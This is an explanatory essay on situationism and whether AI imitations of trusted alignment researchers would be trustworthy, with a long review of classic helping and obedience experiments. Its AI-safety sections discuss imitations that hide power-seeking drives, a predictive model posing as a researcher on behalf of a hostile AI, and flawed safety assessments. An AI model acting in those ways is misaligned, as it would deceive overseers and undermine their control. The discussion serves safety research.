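# Situationism about character and the trustworthiness of AI imitations of a particular person

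## Why might an imitation of a trusted person seem trustworthy?

Situationism is the view in social psychology and philosophy that people's circumstances can explain and predict what they do better than broad character traits, such as honesty, can. It bears on a proposal from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some writers suggest imitating a human researcher whom people already trust, rather than building an unfamiliar machine and hoping that it behaves well. The imitation would do safety research, could work faster than the original researcher, and could be copied many times. The plainest version, which comes up in the discussion around the forum post *Project MIRI as a Service*, is to upload the minds of willing researchers, ideally everyone at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and a few other productive groups, and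 create thousands of copies.

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, worries that AI labour will speed up the building of more capable systems while alignment research, the work of making such systems pursue what people actually want, still depends on slow and scarce humans. He wants to automate that research too, but somebody then has to judge the results. Carlsmith points out that a human colleague's work is easier to judge in one respect, because people often have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do it well. They have less such evidence about an AI. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and whose results humans misjudge in systematic ways. AIs doing this research could therefore produce a convincing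 but badly wrong safety assessment even without intending any sabotage.

Nobody needs to trust a researcher whose results can be tested. In 2026 Anthropic built automated alignment researchers from its general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.8. Each one proposes a method, trains a target model for about half an hour and tries to raise that model's score on safety benchmarks. Anthropic considers this work comparatively safe to automate because the benchmarks show whether a fix works. An imitation of a known person is attractive for research that no benchmark can check, where people rely on what they know about whoever did the work.

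### Emulation and predictive imitation

An emulation would simulate the original's brain in enough detail that the same inner processes produce the same behaviour. A predictive imitation is an AI model trained or prompted to produce what the original would say or do, by whatever inner means. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model that has learned from one person's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

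Human emulation is still hypothetical. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a software replica of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, walking and grooming in a simulated body. The replica cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and mapping all the connections between them is far beyond current technical and economic means, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*. A Stanford project to model the human brain is still planning five years of data collection, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the brain emulation report, guesses that the first human emulation will come by the late 2040s but says it may take 20 to 50 years longer.

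That guess appears in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a sceptical memo. It also estimates that a single emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at most about five times human speed. If those figures are even roughly right, early emulation probably wouldn't offer thousands of fast copies.

Predictive imitations already exist. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes AI models of 200 scientists, each based on 30 to 60 of the scientist's publications. The models picked their scientist's next paper out of ten candidates about half the time. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) made a conversational imitation of a member of their team from ten years of private messages. Anyone who tries the proposal soon will be using a predictive imitation, though the arguments for it often seem to be about emulation.

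### Wentworth and Karnofsky on copying a researcher

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, calls simulating a group of alignment researchers easily the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". He argues that the imitations should do no worse than the researchers themselves, and might do better by running faster. "Do what this person would do" is also a simple training target, and about as well aligned as the person. The person may not be perfectly aligned, but the same researchers would have been doing the work anyway. Wentworth makes the strong assumption that the trained system really adopts this target and no other goal.

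He then distinguishes simulation from prediction, which people confuse. Simulation, the ideal version, consists of uploaded researchers (emulations) who work for a long time in a "stable, research-friendly environment". People usually have prediction in mind, which means prompting a language model for a johnswentworth post from the year 2050. A model that stays close to the writing it has seen will return more of what Wentworth has already written, which is no use. A model that extrapolates very well may infer that a hostile AI has taken over by 2050, and then the most likely text under that heading is whatever such an AI would write while posing as Wentworth. Useful work has to come from a model that extrapolates to a degree between these extremes, and he does not know how wide that range is or whether it is wide enough.

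On Wentworth's account, a prompt conditions a probability distribution by selecting, from all the texts possible under the model, those that begin in the given way. It does not put the author into a different world. If the model gives humanity a 1 in 32 chance of surviving advanced AI, then asking for research from a future in which people survived selects an outcome of probability 1/32, which is five bits of selection (2^5 = 32). If the chance is one in a million, or about 20 bits, most of the surviving futures are strange. A nuclear war or an asteroid might have ended AI research, for example, and blog posts too. Hardly any of these futures contain researchers working undisturbed for decades. Getting those would require altering the model's internals so that it represents a world that is not expected to happen, and Wentworth thought the techniques for this were too immature to rely on.

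Much therefore depends on the stable, research-friendly environment. Wentworth specifies it to rule out a hostile AI. He does not ask whether the researchers would remain the same in a place where no human has ever lived. Still, he grants that an imitation's output depends on its environment as well as on the person it copies.

In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a more specific case that he worked through with Soares, of MIRI. A language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 is assumed to have the raw ability to do a top alignment researcher's job. Its developers then use perhaps ten episodes of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to train it to follow one instruction: act exactly like a given researcher would act. Karnofsky chose this as a simple case that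 he considers well towards the safe end, not as a realistic plan.

Soares and Karnofsky agree that any capable person has some of the drives that would make a powerful AI dangerous, such as keeping options open and gathering resources, and that a decent researcher also reliably avoids plainly terrible acts. Both therefore accept that a fully faithful imitation of her should be safe. They disagree about whether training would produce one. Soares, about 85% confident on the point, expects a model to pick up the drives well before the restraint, because human writing is full of people pursuing goals but gives only ambiguous evidence of restraint. Suppose the researcher, Alice, does not murder strangers for their money. An Alice who secretly wanted to take over the world wouldn't either, because murder would be a bad way to go about it. A model could therefore predict Alice's recorded conduct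 perfectly well while representing the wrong Alice. Karnofsky thinks this is possible but much less likely, partly because he thinks useful alignment research requires less soul-searching about one's goals than Soares thinks it does.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give a broader defence in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few who did would accept human extinction. An advanced imitator that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be a very bad imitation, easy to tell apart from any person, and training strongly discourages bad imitations. Most of the paper rebuts six arguments for how such training could still go wrong. Their conclusion is modest, since a researcher can be quite untrustworthy without causing human extinction. Their claim that few people with total control would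 accept extinction is also about how people would act in a situation that, by their own account, nobody has ever been in.

### What trust means here

Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, treat trust as a kind of reliance with something added. To rely on something is to plan on its happening. Someone who goes away for a week can rely on an automatic feeder to feed her cat, and she will be disappointed if it jams. If a neighbour promises to feed the cat every evening and stays away, he has let her down, which a feeder cannot do. The neighbour is trustworthy in this matter if he is competent to feed the cat and does what he has committed himself to doing. The philosopher Katherine Hawley, whose account supplies the second condition, adds that his motive makes no difference. We can therefore apply this definition to imitations without settling what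 motives they have. Trust is also specific to a task, so the owner may trust the neighbour with her cat but not with her savings.

A person's trustworthiness is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. He may be disposed to come even in a storm, though the week is sunny, and he may also be disposed to read the letters in a desk if he finds it unlocked, though the owner has locked it that week.

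### The transfer argument

Wentworth's short case, the point on which Karnofsky and Soares agree, and much of Cohen and Hutter's reasoning share a form. Suppose that Alice's colleagues have vetted her, meaning that they have judged from her record, her references and some tests that they can trust her with safety research. The argument then runs:

1. In the situations where the imitation will work, Alice herself would do the research competently and keep her commitments.
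2. In those situations the imitation shares Alice's dispositions, so it does what she would do.
3. Therefore the imitation will do the research competently and keep those commitments.

Let A(s) be what Alice would do in situation s, I(s) what the imitation would do, and D the set of situations the imitation will meet at work. The premises are that A(s) is acceptable for every s in D, and that I(s) = A(s) for every s in D. It follows that I(s) is acceptable for every s in D. (People don't always act the same way in the same situation, so strictly the two should match in their probabilities, but the argument works the same way.) The inference is valid, but nobody has observed that either premise holds across D. Vetting covers V, the situations in which colleagues have seen Alice, and comparisons between Alice and the imitation cover T, the situations for which records of her conduct exist.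 Both premises are therefore extrapolated to D, the first from V and the second from T. Machine-learning researchers call such a change from familiar conditions to different ones a distributional shift.

The step from T to D might fail if the copy is imperfect. Soares makes this objection, and the diary example illustrates a milder version of it, in which a model can match everything on record and still go wrong in situations the record doesn't cover. Emulation, if it ever works, would do better because it would copy the causes of Alice's conduct, whereas a predictive imitation has only traces of that conduct. Even then, small errors could matter. Since drugs and minor genetic differences alter personality, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* raises the possibility that uploading someone would produce a person who is in effect drunk or insane.

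Situationism threatens the step from V to D, which concerns only Alice. Her colleagues have watched her in an office, where she has a salary, a reputation and people who would notice if she cheated. If circumstances account for much of her good conduct, her record partly reflects the office. The problem raised by Soares's two Alices therefore applies to her colleagues as well as to the model, because the conduct they have seen is consistent with more than one disposition.

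More accurate copying does not remove the situationist's doubt, because the doubt is about Alice herself. Suppose engineers eliminate every error, so that the imitation does what Alice would do in every situation (I(s) = A(s) for all s). It then has all of Alice's dispositions, including any that no situation has yet brought out, just as a perfect copy of the neighbour would feed the cat but also read the letters. If Alice would cut corners under some pressure she has never faced, the imitation will cut them under that pressure too.

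Some writers on AI safety have reached a similar doubt without drawing on psychology. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether even a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in the extremely unusual circumstances it would face. A reader who later reviewed Karnofsky's post thinks that plenty of people would abuse unlimited power catastrophically, and fears that any imitation might be either too accurate to be safe or too inaccurate to be useful. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, which strongly favors emulation, offers a faster emulation of oneself as proof that a more capable agent can share a weaker one's goals. But it excludes emulations that someone tortures, or runs 10,000 times faster than everything around them until they go insane. Those exclusions concern how people treat the copy, so even a flawless copy would need them.

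A defender of the proposal can shrink D to fit inside V, so that the imitation works only in surroundings much like those in which colleagues came to trust Alice. Wentworth's stable environment could serve this purpose, although he wanted it for another. How much this would limit the imitation's usefulness depends on what the research requires. Soares argues that research good enough to matter inherently puts the researcher in new situations, through long chains of reasoning that change how she sees the problem and may leave her knowing how to take over the world. Nobody has vetted Alice in those situations. If Karnofsky is right that useful research can be narrower and less reflective, the imitation might never have to face them.

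## What did the experiments on situation and conduct find, and have the results held up?

Psychologists have studied since the 1920s whether a person's conduct in one situation predicts their conduct in another. In the earliest large study, published in 1928, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal while the children believed that nobody would find out. As Darley and Batson (1973) summarize the results in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, a child's honesty on one occasion gave little indication of how honest the same child would be on another.

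Psychologists express such findings as a correlation, written r, which is 0 when two measurements are unrelated, 1 when they rise in exact step, and negative when one falls as the other rises. The children's scores on different kinds of honesty test correlated at only about .23 on average. But copying from an answer key in one exam correlated at about .8 with copying from a key in a similar exam six months later. The children therefore had a good deal of stability, meaning that they acted the same way when much the same situation recurred. They had little consistency, which would have meant acting honestly across the different situations that call for honesty. A teacher who caught a boy copying could expect him to copy again, but she had learned little about whether he would steal. Roger Burton reanalysed the data in 1963 and found rather more general honesty than Hartshorne and May had,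 though still not much.

### The personality coefficient

Walter Mischel argued that this pattern was a problem for the whole of personality psychology. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), he reviewed studies that compared people's scores on personality tests with their behavior, and found that the correlation seldom exceeded about .3. He called this typical figure the personality coefficient.

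Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measurement that the other accounts for, so a correlation of .3 accounts for 9%. That share is small, but a correlation of .3 can still be useful. Suppose that half of all researchers would admit an embarrassing error in some situation, and that scores on an honesty test correlate with admitting it at .3. Then about 65% of the researchers in the top half of the scores would admit the error, against 35% in the bottom half. An employer who picks from the top half raises the chance of getting someone who would admit it from 50% to 65%, which is a worthwhile gain but far from a guarantee.

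The coefficient describes how well one test predicts one act. Averages over many acts are easier to predict, because luck and passing circumstances partly cancel out. But .3 may overstate how well some tests predict conduct. Atherton, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Why Has Personality Psychology Played an Outsized Role in the Credibility Revolution?*, acknowledge that many studies in their field use people's reports about themselves to measure both the trait and the conduct, which inflates the correlation. They also recall that, during the quarrel Mischel started, American personality psychologists in the 1970s and 1980s feared for their jobs and journals. They suspect that this fear pushed the field towards large samples and careful measurement.

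The philosopher John Doris still relied on the coefficient in 2022, arguing that correlations of .3 or less are too small for the broad traits that people ascribe to each other. He used a convention that counts .1 as small, .3 as medium and .5 as large. Romero (2025), in *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble*, objects that such labels obscure how much a correlation matters. A treatment that reliably reduced suicide would matter a great deal even with an r of .1. People are also poor judges of correlations. When shown a scatterplot, they see almost nothing below .2 and badly underestimate anything between .2 and .6. Romero prefers another of Doris's claims, that traits influence conduct less, and situations more, than people expect. Establishing that would require measurements of what people expect, and he doubts that the literature contains enough of them.

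### Hurried seminarians

Darley and Batson based their experiment on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite walk past a wounded man and a religious outcast stops to help him. Over three days in December 1970, they sent 40 students of Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to a neighbouring building to record a short talk. Some were to speak about the parable, the others about careers for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were late and had better hurry, others that everything was ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a shabby man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

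Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of those in a hurry. The groups were small. The published percentages fit only one set of whole numbers, namely 5 students out of 8, 10 out of 22 and 1 out of 10. If two of the unhurried students who helped had not, the 63% would have been 38%.

The drop from 63% to 10% also can't be compared directly with a correlation of .3, because the two figures are on different scales. Expressed as a correlation, the effect of hurry on helping was –.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in who helped. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer did this conversion for several classic situationist experiments and got values of around .4 each time. Situations of this sort therefore seem to predict a single act only somewhat better than a personality test does.

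None of Darley and Batson's measures of religious outlook predicted who would stop; the correlations lay between –.03 and .06. This is weaker evidence against traits than it seems, because a study of 40 people has only about an even chance of detecting a true correlation of .3, the size of Mischel's coefficient. Among students who were about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, against 29% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant, meaning chance could too easily have produced it. The experiment was too small to settle whether the sermon made a difference, though people retelling it tend to say it made none.

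In interviews afterwards, almost all the students mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help. Many of the hurried ones had not realized this as they passed him. Others seemed to have chosen not to stop, and arrived agitated. Darley and Batson think these students were torn between helping the man and getting to where the experimenter was counting on them to be, and that this conflict explains their conduct better than callousness does.

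Religious outlook did seem to matter to how the 16 helpers helped. Those with strongly orthodox beliefs were more inclined to press on with a plan of their own, such as taking the man for coffee, after he said he was all right. Darley and Batson suggest that the situation governs whether people stop, which they decide in an instant, while deciding how to help takes longer and leaves room for personality. They came up with this explanation after seeing the data from 16 people, so it is only a hypothesis. If it is right, it's good news for Alice, since a researcher makes most of her decisions slowly.

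FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, keeps an atlas of attempts to repeat published findings. Its page *Studies published in the 1970s* covers 64 studies and has no entry for the seminarians. This isn't evidence against the result, because the atlas may have missed a replication or nobody may have tried one. But without a recorded replication, one of the best-known statistics in social psychology rests on eight unhurried students and ten hurried ones.

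### Noise, small change and bystanders

Mathews and Canon (1975), in *Environmental Noise Level as a Determinant of Helping Behavior*, tested whether loud noise makes people less helpful. In their laboratory, 52 men waited, one at a time, beside an accomplice who stood up and dropped an armful of journals and papers. At the room's natural 48 decibels, 72% of the men got up to help him. With white noise, 67% helped at 65 decibels and 37% at 85 decibels. The difference among the three groups fell just short of statistical significance, but the downward trend was significant.

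They then moved to a quiet street, where an accomplice carrying two heavy boxes spilled some books in front of each of 80 men walking by alone. He wore a cast from wrist to shoulder for half of the men, and another accomplice ran a lawn mower without its muffler, at about 87 decibels, for half of them. Without the mower, 80% of the men helped when he wore the cast and 20% helped when he didn't. With the mower running, the figures were 15% and 10%.

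The cast gave passers-by a good reason to help, but in the noise they hardly responded to it. Mathews and Canon propose that noise narrows attention to whatever a person is already doing, so that he misses signs that somebody needs him. People on the street might instead have wanted to get away from the mower, but that can't explain the laboratory result, because the men there had to stay in the noise whether they helped or not. Narrowed attention also fits the seminarians who passed the man without taking in his condition. It matters for trust because it may stop a well-meaning person from acting on her good motives. However, the street study had only 20 men in each condition, and the accomplices knew whether the noise was on, though they weren't told the hypothesis. FORRT's list has no replication of it either.

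Isen and Levin's 1972 study has fared worse. They left a dime in the coin return of a pay phone for some callers to find, then had a woman drop a folder of papers in the caller's path. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 (88%) helped her, compared with 1 of the 25 others (4%). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes problems with replicating this result. Blevins and Murphy found no effect of the dime in a 1974 phone booth study. Levin and Isen extended the idea to people who came across an apparently lost letter. FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* records one attempt to repeat that version, in which people who had found a dime mailed the letter no more often than people who hadn't. Two field experiments in *Feeling Good and Helping* also failed to support the link between a small windfall and helping.

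Mood may still have some influence. The same encyclopedia entry cites many other studies that linked good moods to more helping, and Underwood, Berenson and colleagues (1976), in *Attention, Negative Affect, and Altruism*, found that people leaving sad films gave less to charity than people leaving neutral ones. But when Dempsey and Mann (2017), in *Guilt, Shame, Sympathy, and Prosocial Behavior*, tried to replicate and extend earlier work by making 202 students feel guilt, shame or sympathy over a broken computer, they found no differences between the conditions. It is still reasonable to believe that mood makes some difference to generosity, but no longer that a coin can make an unhelpful crowd helpful.

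Other people's behaviour is a more promising influence. In a 1969 experiment by Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those who sat beside a stranger who did nothing. Critics call the set-up artificial and cite a study of real streets, in which Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) examined 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and Britain. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the incidents. This doesn't contradict the laboratory result, because on average 3.76 people stepped in out of about 16 present, so most individuals still stood by. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular person needs to know how likely that individual is to help, rather than how likely it is that anyone in a crowd will.

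### Milgram's obedience experiments

Stanley Milgram ran his experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. *The Indeterminacy Paradox* (Vranas, 2004), a philosophical paper on judging character, describes the usual procedure. A volunteer who answered an advertisement for a study of memory meets a second volunteer, who is really an accomplice. A rigged draw makes the accomplice the "learner", and the experimenter straps him into a chair. The real volunteer sits in the next room at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts, and is told to give a stronger shock after every wrong answer. The learner receives no shocks, but the volunteer hears recordings of him protesting, demanding to be let out and screaming, then silence after 330 volts. If the volunteer wants to stop, the experimenter urges him on up to four times, ending with "you have no other choice, you must go on".

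In the version people usually quote, 26 of 40 participants (65%) went on to 450 volts. This is one case where somebody measured what people expect, as Romero asks. Milgram described the set-up to a group of psychiatrists, who predicted that about one person in a thousand would go to 450 volts.

Milgram ran many variations, most with 40 participants. Some of them changed the result enormously:

| Arrangement | Share who went to 450 volts |
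|---|---|
| Another person works the switches while the participant does a side task | 92.5% |
| The learner is in the next room and audible (the usual version) | 65% |
| The learner is in the same room | 40% |
| The participant has to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| The experimenter leaves and gives his orders by telephone | 21% |
| Two fellow "teachers", both accomplices, refuse to go on | 10% |
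| Two experimenters give contradictory orders | 0% |

The participants came from much the same population each time, so differences in character can hardly explain a range from 0% to 92.5%. The changes to the situation weren't trivial, since a victim in the same room or a colleague who refuses gives a person a reason to stop.

No university would now allow the full procedure, so Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. Four in five of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the end, which made willingness to pass it a reasonable substitute for full obedience. In Burger's study, 70% of participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues ran a similar shortened version in Poland and reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 people pressed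 every button. These two experiments don't show how many people would go to 450 volts today, but they make it hard to dismiss the obedience as a peculiarity of America in the 1960s.

The most damaging criticism is that participants may not have believed the shocks were real. The experimenter stayed calm while a man screamed, so they might have inferred that the man was in no danger. Vranas replies that participants sweated, trembled and dug their nails into their flesh, which would be strange if they thought the shocks were fake. He also cites an experiment by Charles Sheridan and Richard King in which participants gave a puppy real shocks, and 20 out of 26 continued to the highest shock level.

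Vranas concludes that about 64% of participants obeyed while believing the shocks were real. He multiplies the 80% who went at least halfway, to 225 volts, in the usual version by the share of Milgram's participants, also about 80%, who said on a later questionnaire that they had been at least fairly sure the shocks were real. The multiplication is only right if doubters and believers were equally obedient, and there is evidence that they weren't. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) found an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant in the archives. It showed that in 18 of 23 variations, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts.

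Vranas's point still holds, but only just. In the worst case, where every doubter obeyed, 60% (80% minus 20%) went at least halfway believing they were hurting someone, and 45% (65% minus 20%) went to 450 volts believing it. So it is secure that a great many people would knowingly go a long way, but not that most would go all the way. Archival work has raised other doubts. Augustine Brannigan, a sociologist at the University of Calgary, draws on it in a book about how far the famous experiments of this period can be validated or repeated.

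### The Stanford prison study

In 1971 Philip Zimbardo turned a Stanford basement into a mock prison and randomly assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners. Guards humiliated and bullied the prisoners, and Zimbardo ended the experiment after six days instead of the planned two weeks. For decades textbooks presented this as proof that a role can make ordinary people cruel.

Nobody should use the Stanford prison experiment for that purpose now. According to The Stanford Daily's *Unchaining the Stanford Prison Experiment*, the journalist Ben Blum published participants' statements in 2018 that they had been acting, along with archival footage that he presented as evidence that Zimbardo and his staff had worked to draw out the behaviour they wanted. A French book by Thibault Le Texier, published two months earlier, lists more criticisms. Critics have since called for textbooks to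 drop the study. When the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher set up another mock prison with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their power and the prisoners brought the system down. If Zimbardo's staff coached the guards, his study, like Milgram's, shows people doing what an experimenter wants, but it was far less well controlled.

### Trivial cues and reasons

The philosopher Mark Alfano, who once used such experiments against traditional ideas of character, has since sorted them into two kinds. In *A plague on both your houses*, he says the studies that worried philosophers most were those in which something irrelevant, such as a smell, a dropped coin or a word seen in passing, changed what people did. Those studies replicate badly or not at all. He argues that the situational features with strong effects are ones that give people reasons, good or bad, such as having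 a job to do, facing blame or being able to deceive someone.

For the failures, Alfano relies on the Many Labs projects, in which dozens of laboratories reran the same experiments with shared materials. The first, reported in 2014, tested 13 effects on more than 6,000 people and reproduced ten. Both clear failures were priming effects, in which brief exposure to something, here an American flag or a picture of money, is supposed to shift people's attitudes. The second project tested 28 effects and reproduced about half. None of the Many Labs projects reran the experiments on hurry, noise or obedience, so they support Alfano on priming but don't show whether those experiments would replicate.

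Alfano is wrong about one class of trivial cues. He groups framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes the answer, with priming. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, separates them. In the standard example, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the same programme is described as letting 400 die, most prefer the gamble. Many Labs reproduced this effect easily. Knobe thinks people hold several stable intuitions that contradict each other, and that the wording brings out one or another. He thinks it is a mistake to conclude that any small thing in the room can sway people's judgements.

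Training doesn't seem to prevent such effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that professional philosophers' verdicts on familiar moral puzzles depended on the order in which they read them. In some cases the order affected philosophers and not laypeople. The study tested judgements about stories rather than conduct, but much of what anybody would want from Alice is judgement, and her verdict on a safety argument could depend on its wording.

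Alfano bases his other claim, that features which give people reasons have strong effects, mainly on work by John Rauthmann and colleagues (2014). They wanted a standard list of the features of situations, comparable to the Big Five personality traits, and arrived at eight, known by the acronym DIAMONDS. Duty means that there is a job to do, and intellect that there is a chance to show one's intelligence. The others are adversity (in Alfano's gloss, a reaction to blame), mating, positivity, negativity, deception and sociality. Alfano reports that these eight explain between 24% and 74% of the variance in people's behaviour, depending on the behaviour, and that traits explain between 3% and 18%. He also describes the difference as roughly twofold, but the lower ends of his two ranges differ by a factor of eight and the upper ends by a factor of about four.

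The range for traits is about what Mischel would have predicted, since 3% to 18% of variance corresponds to correlations from about .17 to .42. The range for situations is harder to interpret. Participants described a situation they had been in, rated it on the eight dimensions and reported how they had behaved. Someone who remembers having a job to do will usually also remember working, so the two ratings agree almost by definition. Both ratings also come from the same person's memory, a design that Atherton and colleagues warn about. The situation ratings partly depend on the rater's personality too, because an anxious woman and a calm one may rate the same meeting differently. The study is therefore good evidence that people do different things at work, on a date and in a quarrel, but it hardly helps in estimating how often somebody with a job to do will cheat at it.

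Milgram's variations are better evidence for Alfano. The experimenter controlled the situation, an observer recorded the conduct, and the features that changed it (a visible victim, a dissenting colleague, a second authority who says stop) were all reasons to act one way or the other. Hurry partly fits too, since somebody was waiting for the seminarians. Noise doesn't fit, because a running lawn mower is no reason to leave a man with a broken arm to pick up his own books, yet it had a large effect. No replication has tested that result, so Alfano could reasonably wait for one before conceding the point. But if Mathews and Canon are right about attention, some circumstances affect conduct by keeping people from noticing reasons, and these fit neither of Alfano's two kinds.

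### What a careful reader can rely on

The obedience results are the most secure of the experimental findings. Many ordinary people will follow an authority's orders a long way into what looks like serious harm, and how many do so depends heavily on how the experiment is set up, although the exact 65% depends on how many participants believed the shocks were real. Research from Hartshorne and May onwards has shown almost as securely that one measurement of a trait only modestly predicts one act in a different kind of situation, while people are much more predictable when a familiar situation recurs. Time pressure and passive companions very probably reduce helping, but the original experiments were too small to establish by how much. An effect of noise is plausible. The dime, priming and prison studies should be given no weight as evidence.

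The encyclopedia's entry on moral psychology defends using the body of work as a whole, because conclusions should rest on many converging findings, not a few famous ones. It also reports that all mainstream parties now accept that conduct depends on the person and the situation together. That is fair, but how the two combine also matters, and nearly all these experiments are limited in what they can show about it. Darley and Batson saw each student once, and Milgram's participants each took part in one variation. Such designs measure how a situation changes a group's conduct, but they can't show whether the people who behave best in easy conditions also hold out longest in hard ones.

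If the seminary percentages were exact, at least 53% of the students (63% minus 10%) would have stopped when unhurried and walked on when late. Each of them might still have had a quite stable threshold, a degree of hurry beyond which he would no longer stop, with some thresholds much higher than others. In that case, character would be real, but watching people who are never in a hurry would reveal almost nothing about their thresholds.

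Harman (2009), in *Skepticism about Character Traits*, suspects that this error makes the existence of character seem obvious. He compares people who trust their impressions of character to psychotherapists who are sure, from personal experience alone, that their kind of therapy works.

The psychologist John Sabini and his colleagues replied in 2001 that the really fundamental error is believing in a fundamental attribution error, because nobody has said clearly what the mistake is. They agreed, though, that observers often infer traits from too little evidence. In *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, Clarke doubts that the effects found in laboratories pervade everyday judgements of people.

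Doris has another explanation that doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out. Most people live within a fairly narrow range of situations, and even close friends see each other on a limited number of similar occasions. The regularity they notice in each other is real, but it may come from the regularity of their circumstances. A colleague who never made the attribution error could still judge Alice only by her conduct at the office.

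### How far Harman and Doris go

Harman made the more sweeping claims. Kupperman (2001), in *The Indispensability of Character*, quotes him as writing that a person of seemingly good character will do pretty much what anyone else would do in exactly the same situation, allowing for random variation. In the abstract of his 1999 paper, listed on PhilArchive, Harman wrote that there is no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense. Croom (2014) quotes a 2000 paper in which Harman urged people to "abandon all talk of virtue and character". By 2009 he no longer held that social psychology demonstrates that there are no character traits, only that it undermines people's confidence that there obviously are.

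Doris once summed up his view as "people typically lack character", but he called that a crude way to put it. He believes in local traits, dispositions that are stable over time but specific to one kind of situation. A woman might be reliably honest about her expenses but reliably evasive about missed deadlines. Doris calls personality fragmented, a collection of many such traits, some admirable and some not. Vranas goes further, arguing that most people would behave admirably in many situations and deplorably in many others, and are therefore neither good, nor bad, nor anything in between.

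If Harman's early claim were true, vetting Alice before hiring her would be nearly pointless, because any other competent researcher would behave as she does. If Doris is right, her record is good evidence of how she will behave as long as her circumstances stay similar.

A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Doris never gives a satisfactory account of what counts as a situation, and so leaves open how narrow a local trait is. Alice's trait might be honesty at work, honesty about money, or honesty about money when somebody will check. Doris thinks local traits are probably very narrow, so that a person might reliably help in one situation but not in another that looks almost the same. If he's right, Alice could behave differently after a transfer to the office next door. But Hartshorne and May found that schoolchildren who copied from an answer key did so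 again half a year later in a different exam, which suggests that traits aren't quite that narrow.

Doris also draws practical advice from his view. Suppose a colleague with whom you have long flirted invites you to dinner while your spouse is away. Doris advises staying at home rather than trusting your character to keep you faithful, because sincerely valuing fidelity beforehand is a poor guide to what you will do after some wine. Montmarquet (2003), in *Moral Character and Social Science Research*, makes a point that supports this advice, perhaps more than he intended. He pays his bills on the first of each month, while a richer neighbour sinks into debt by spending lavishly on mistresses. In the neighbour's position Montmarquet might behave much as the neighbour does, but his character is part of the reason he isn't in that position. Psychologists assign people to situations, so their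 experiments miss character's effect on which situations people end up in. That effect doesn't protect someone whom others have placed in a situation she would have avoided.

### Merritt on the company people keep

Maria Merritt agrees with the situationists that people rarely have traits that hold up against every contrary pressure, but she doesn't think virtue requires such traits. Her view, usually cited to *Virtue Ethics and Situationist Personality Psychology* (Merritt 2000), owes more to David Hume than to Aristotle. For Merritt, it matters that a person steadily acts well in the life she actually leads. That steadiness is no less valuable even if it depends on friends, colleagues and institutions that keep expecting and rewarding good conduct.

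Harman illustrates the idea with Nazi Germany. He holds that Germans who failed to resist the persecution of the Jews were horrible people because of what they did, while citizens of Connecticut were not, even if they would have done the same had they lived in Germany. So on Merritt's conception, people have traits within a social setting, and those traits don't imply anything about how they would act elsewhere. Alfano similarly argues in a 2013 book that virtue requires social reinforcement and that people who are told they are generous tend to become more so.

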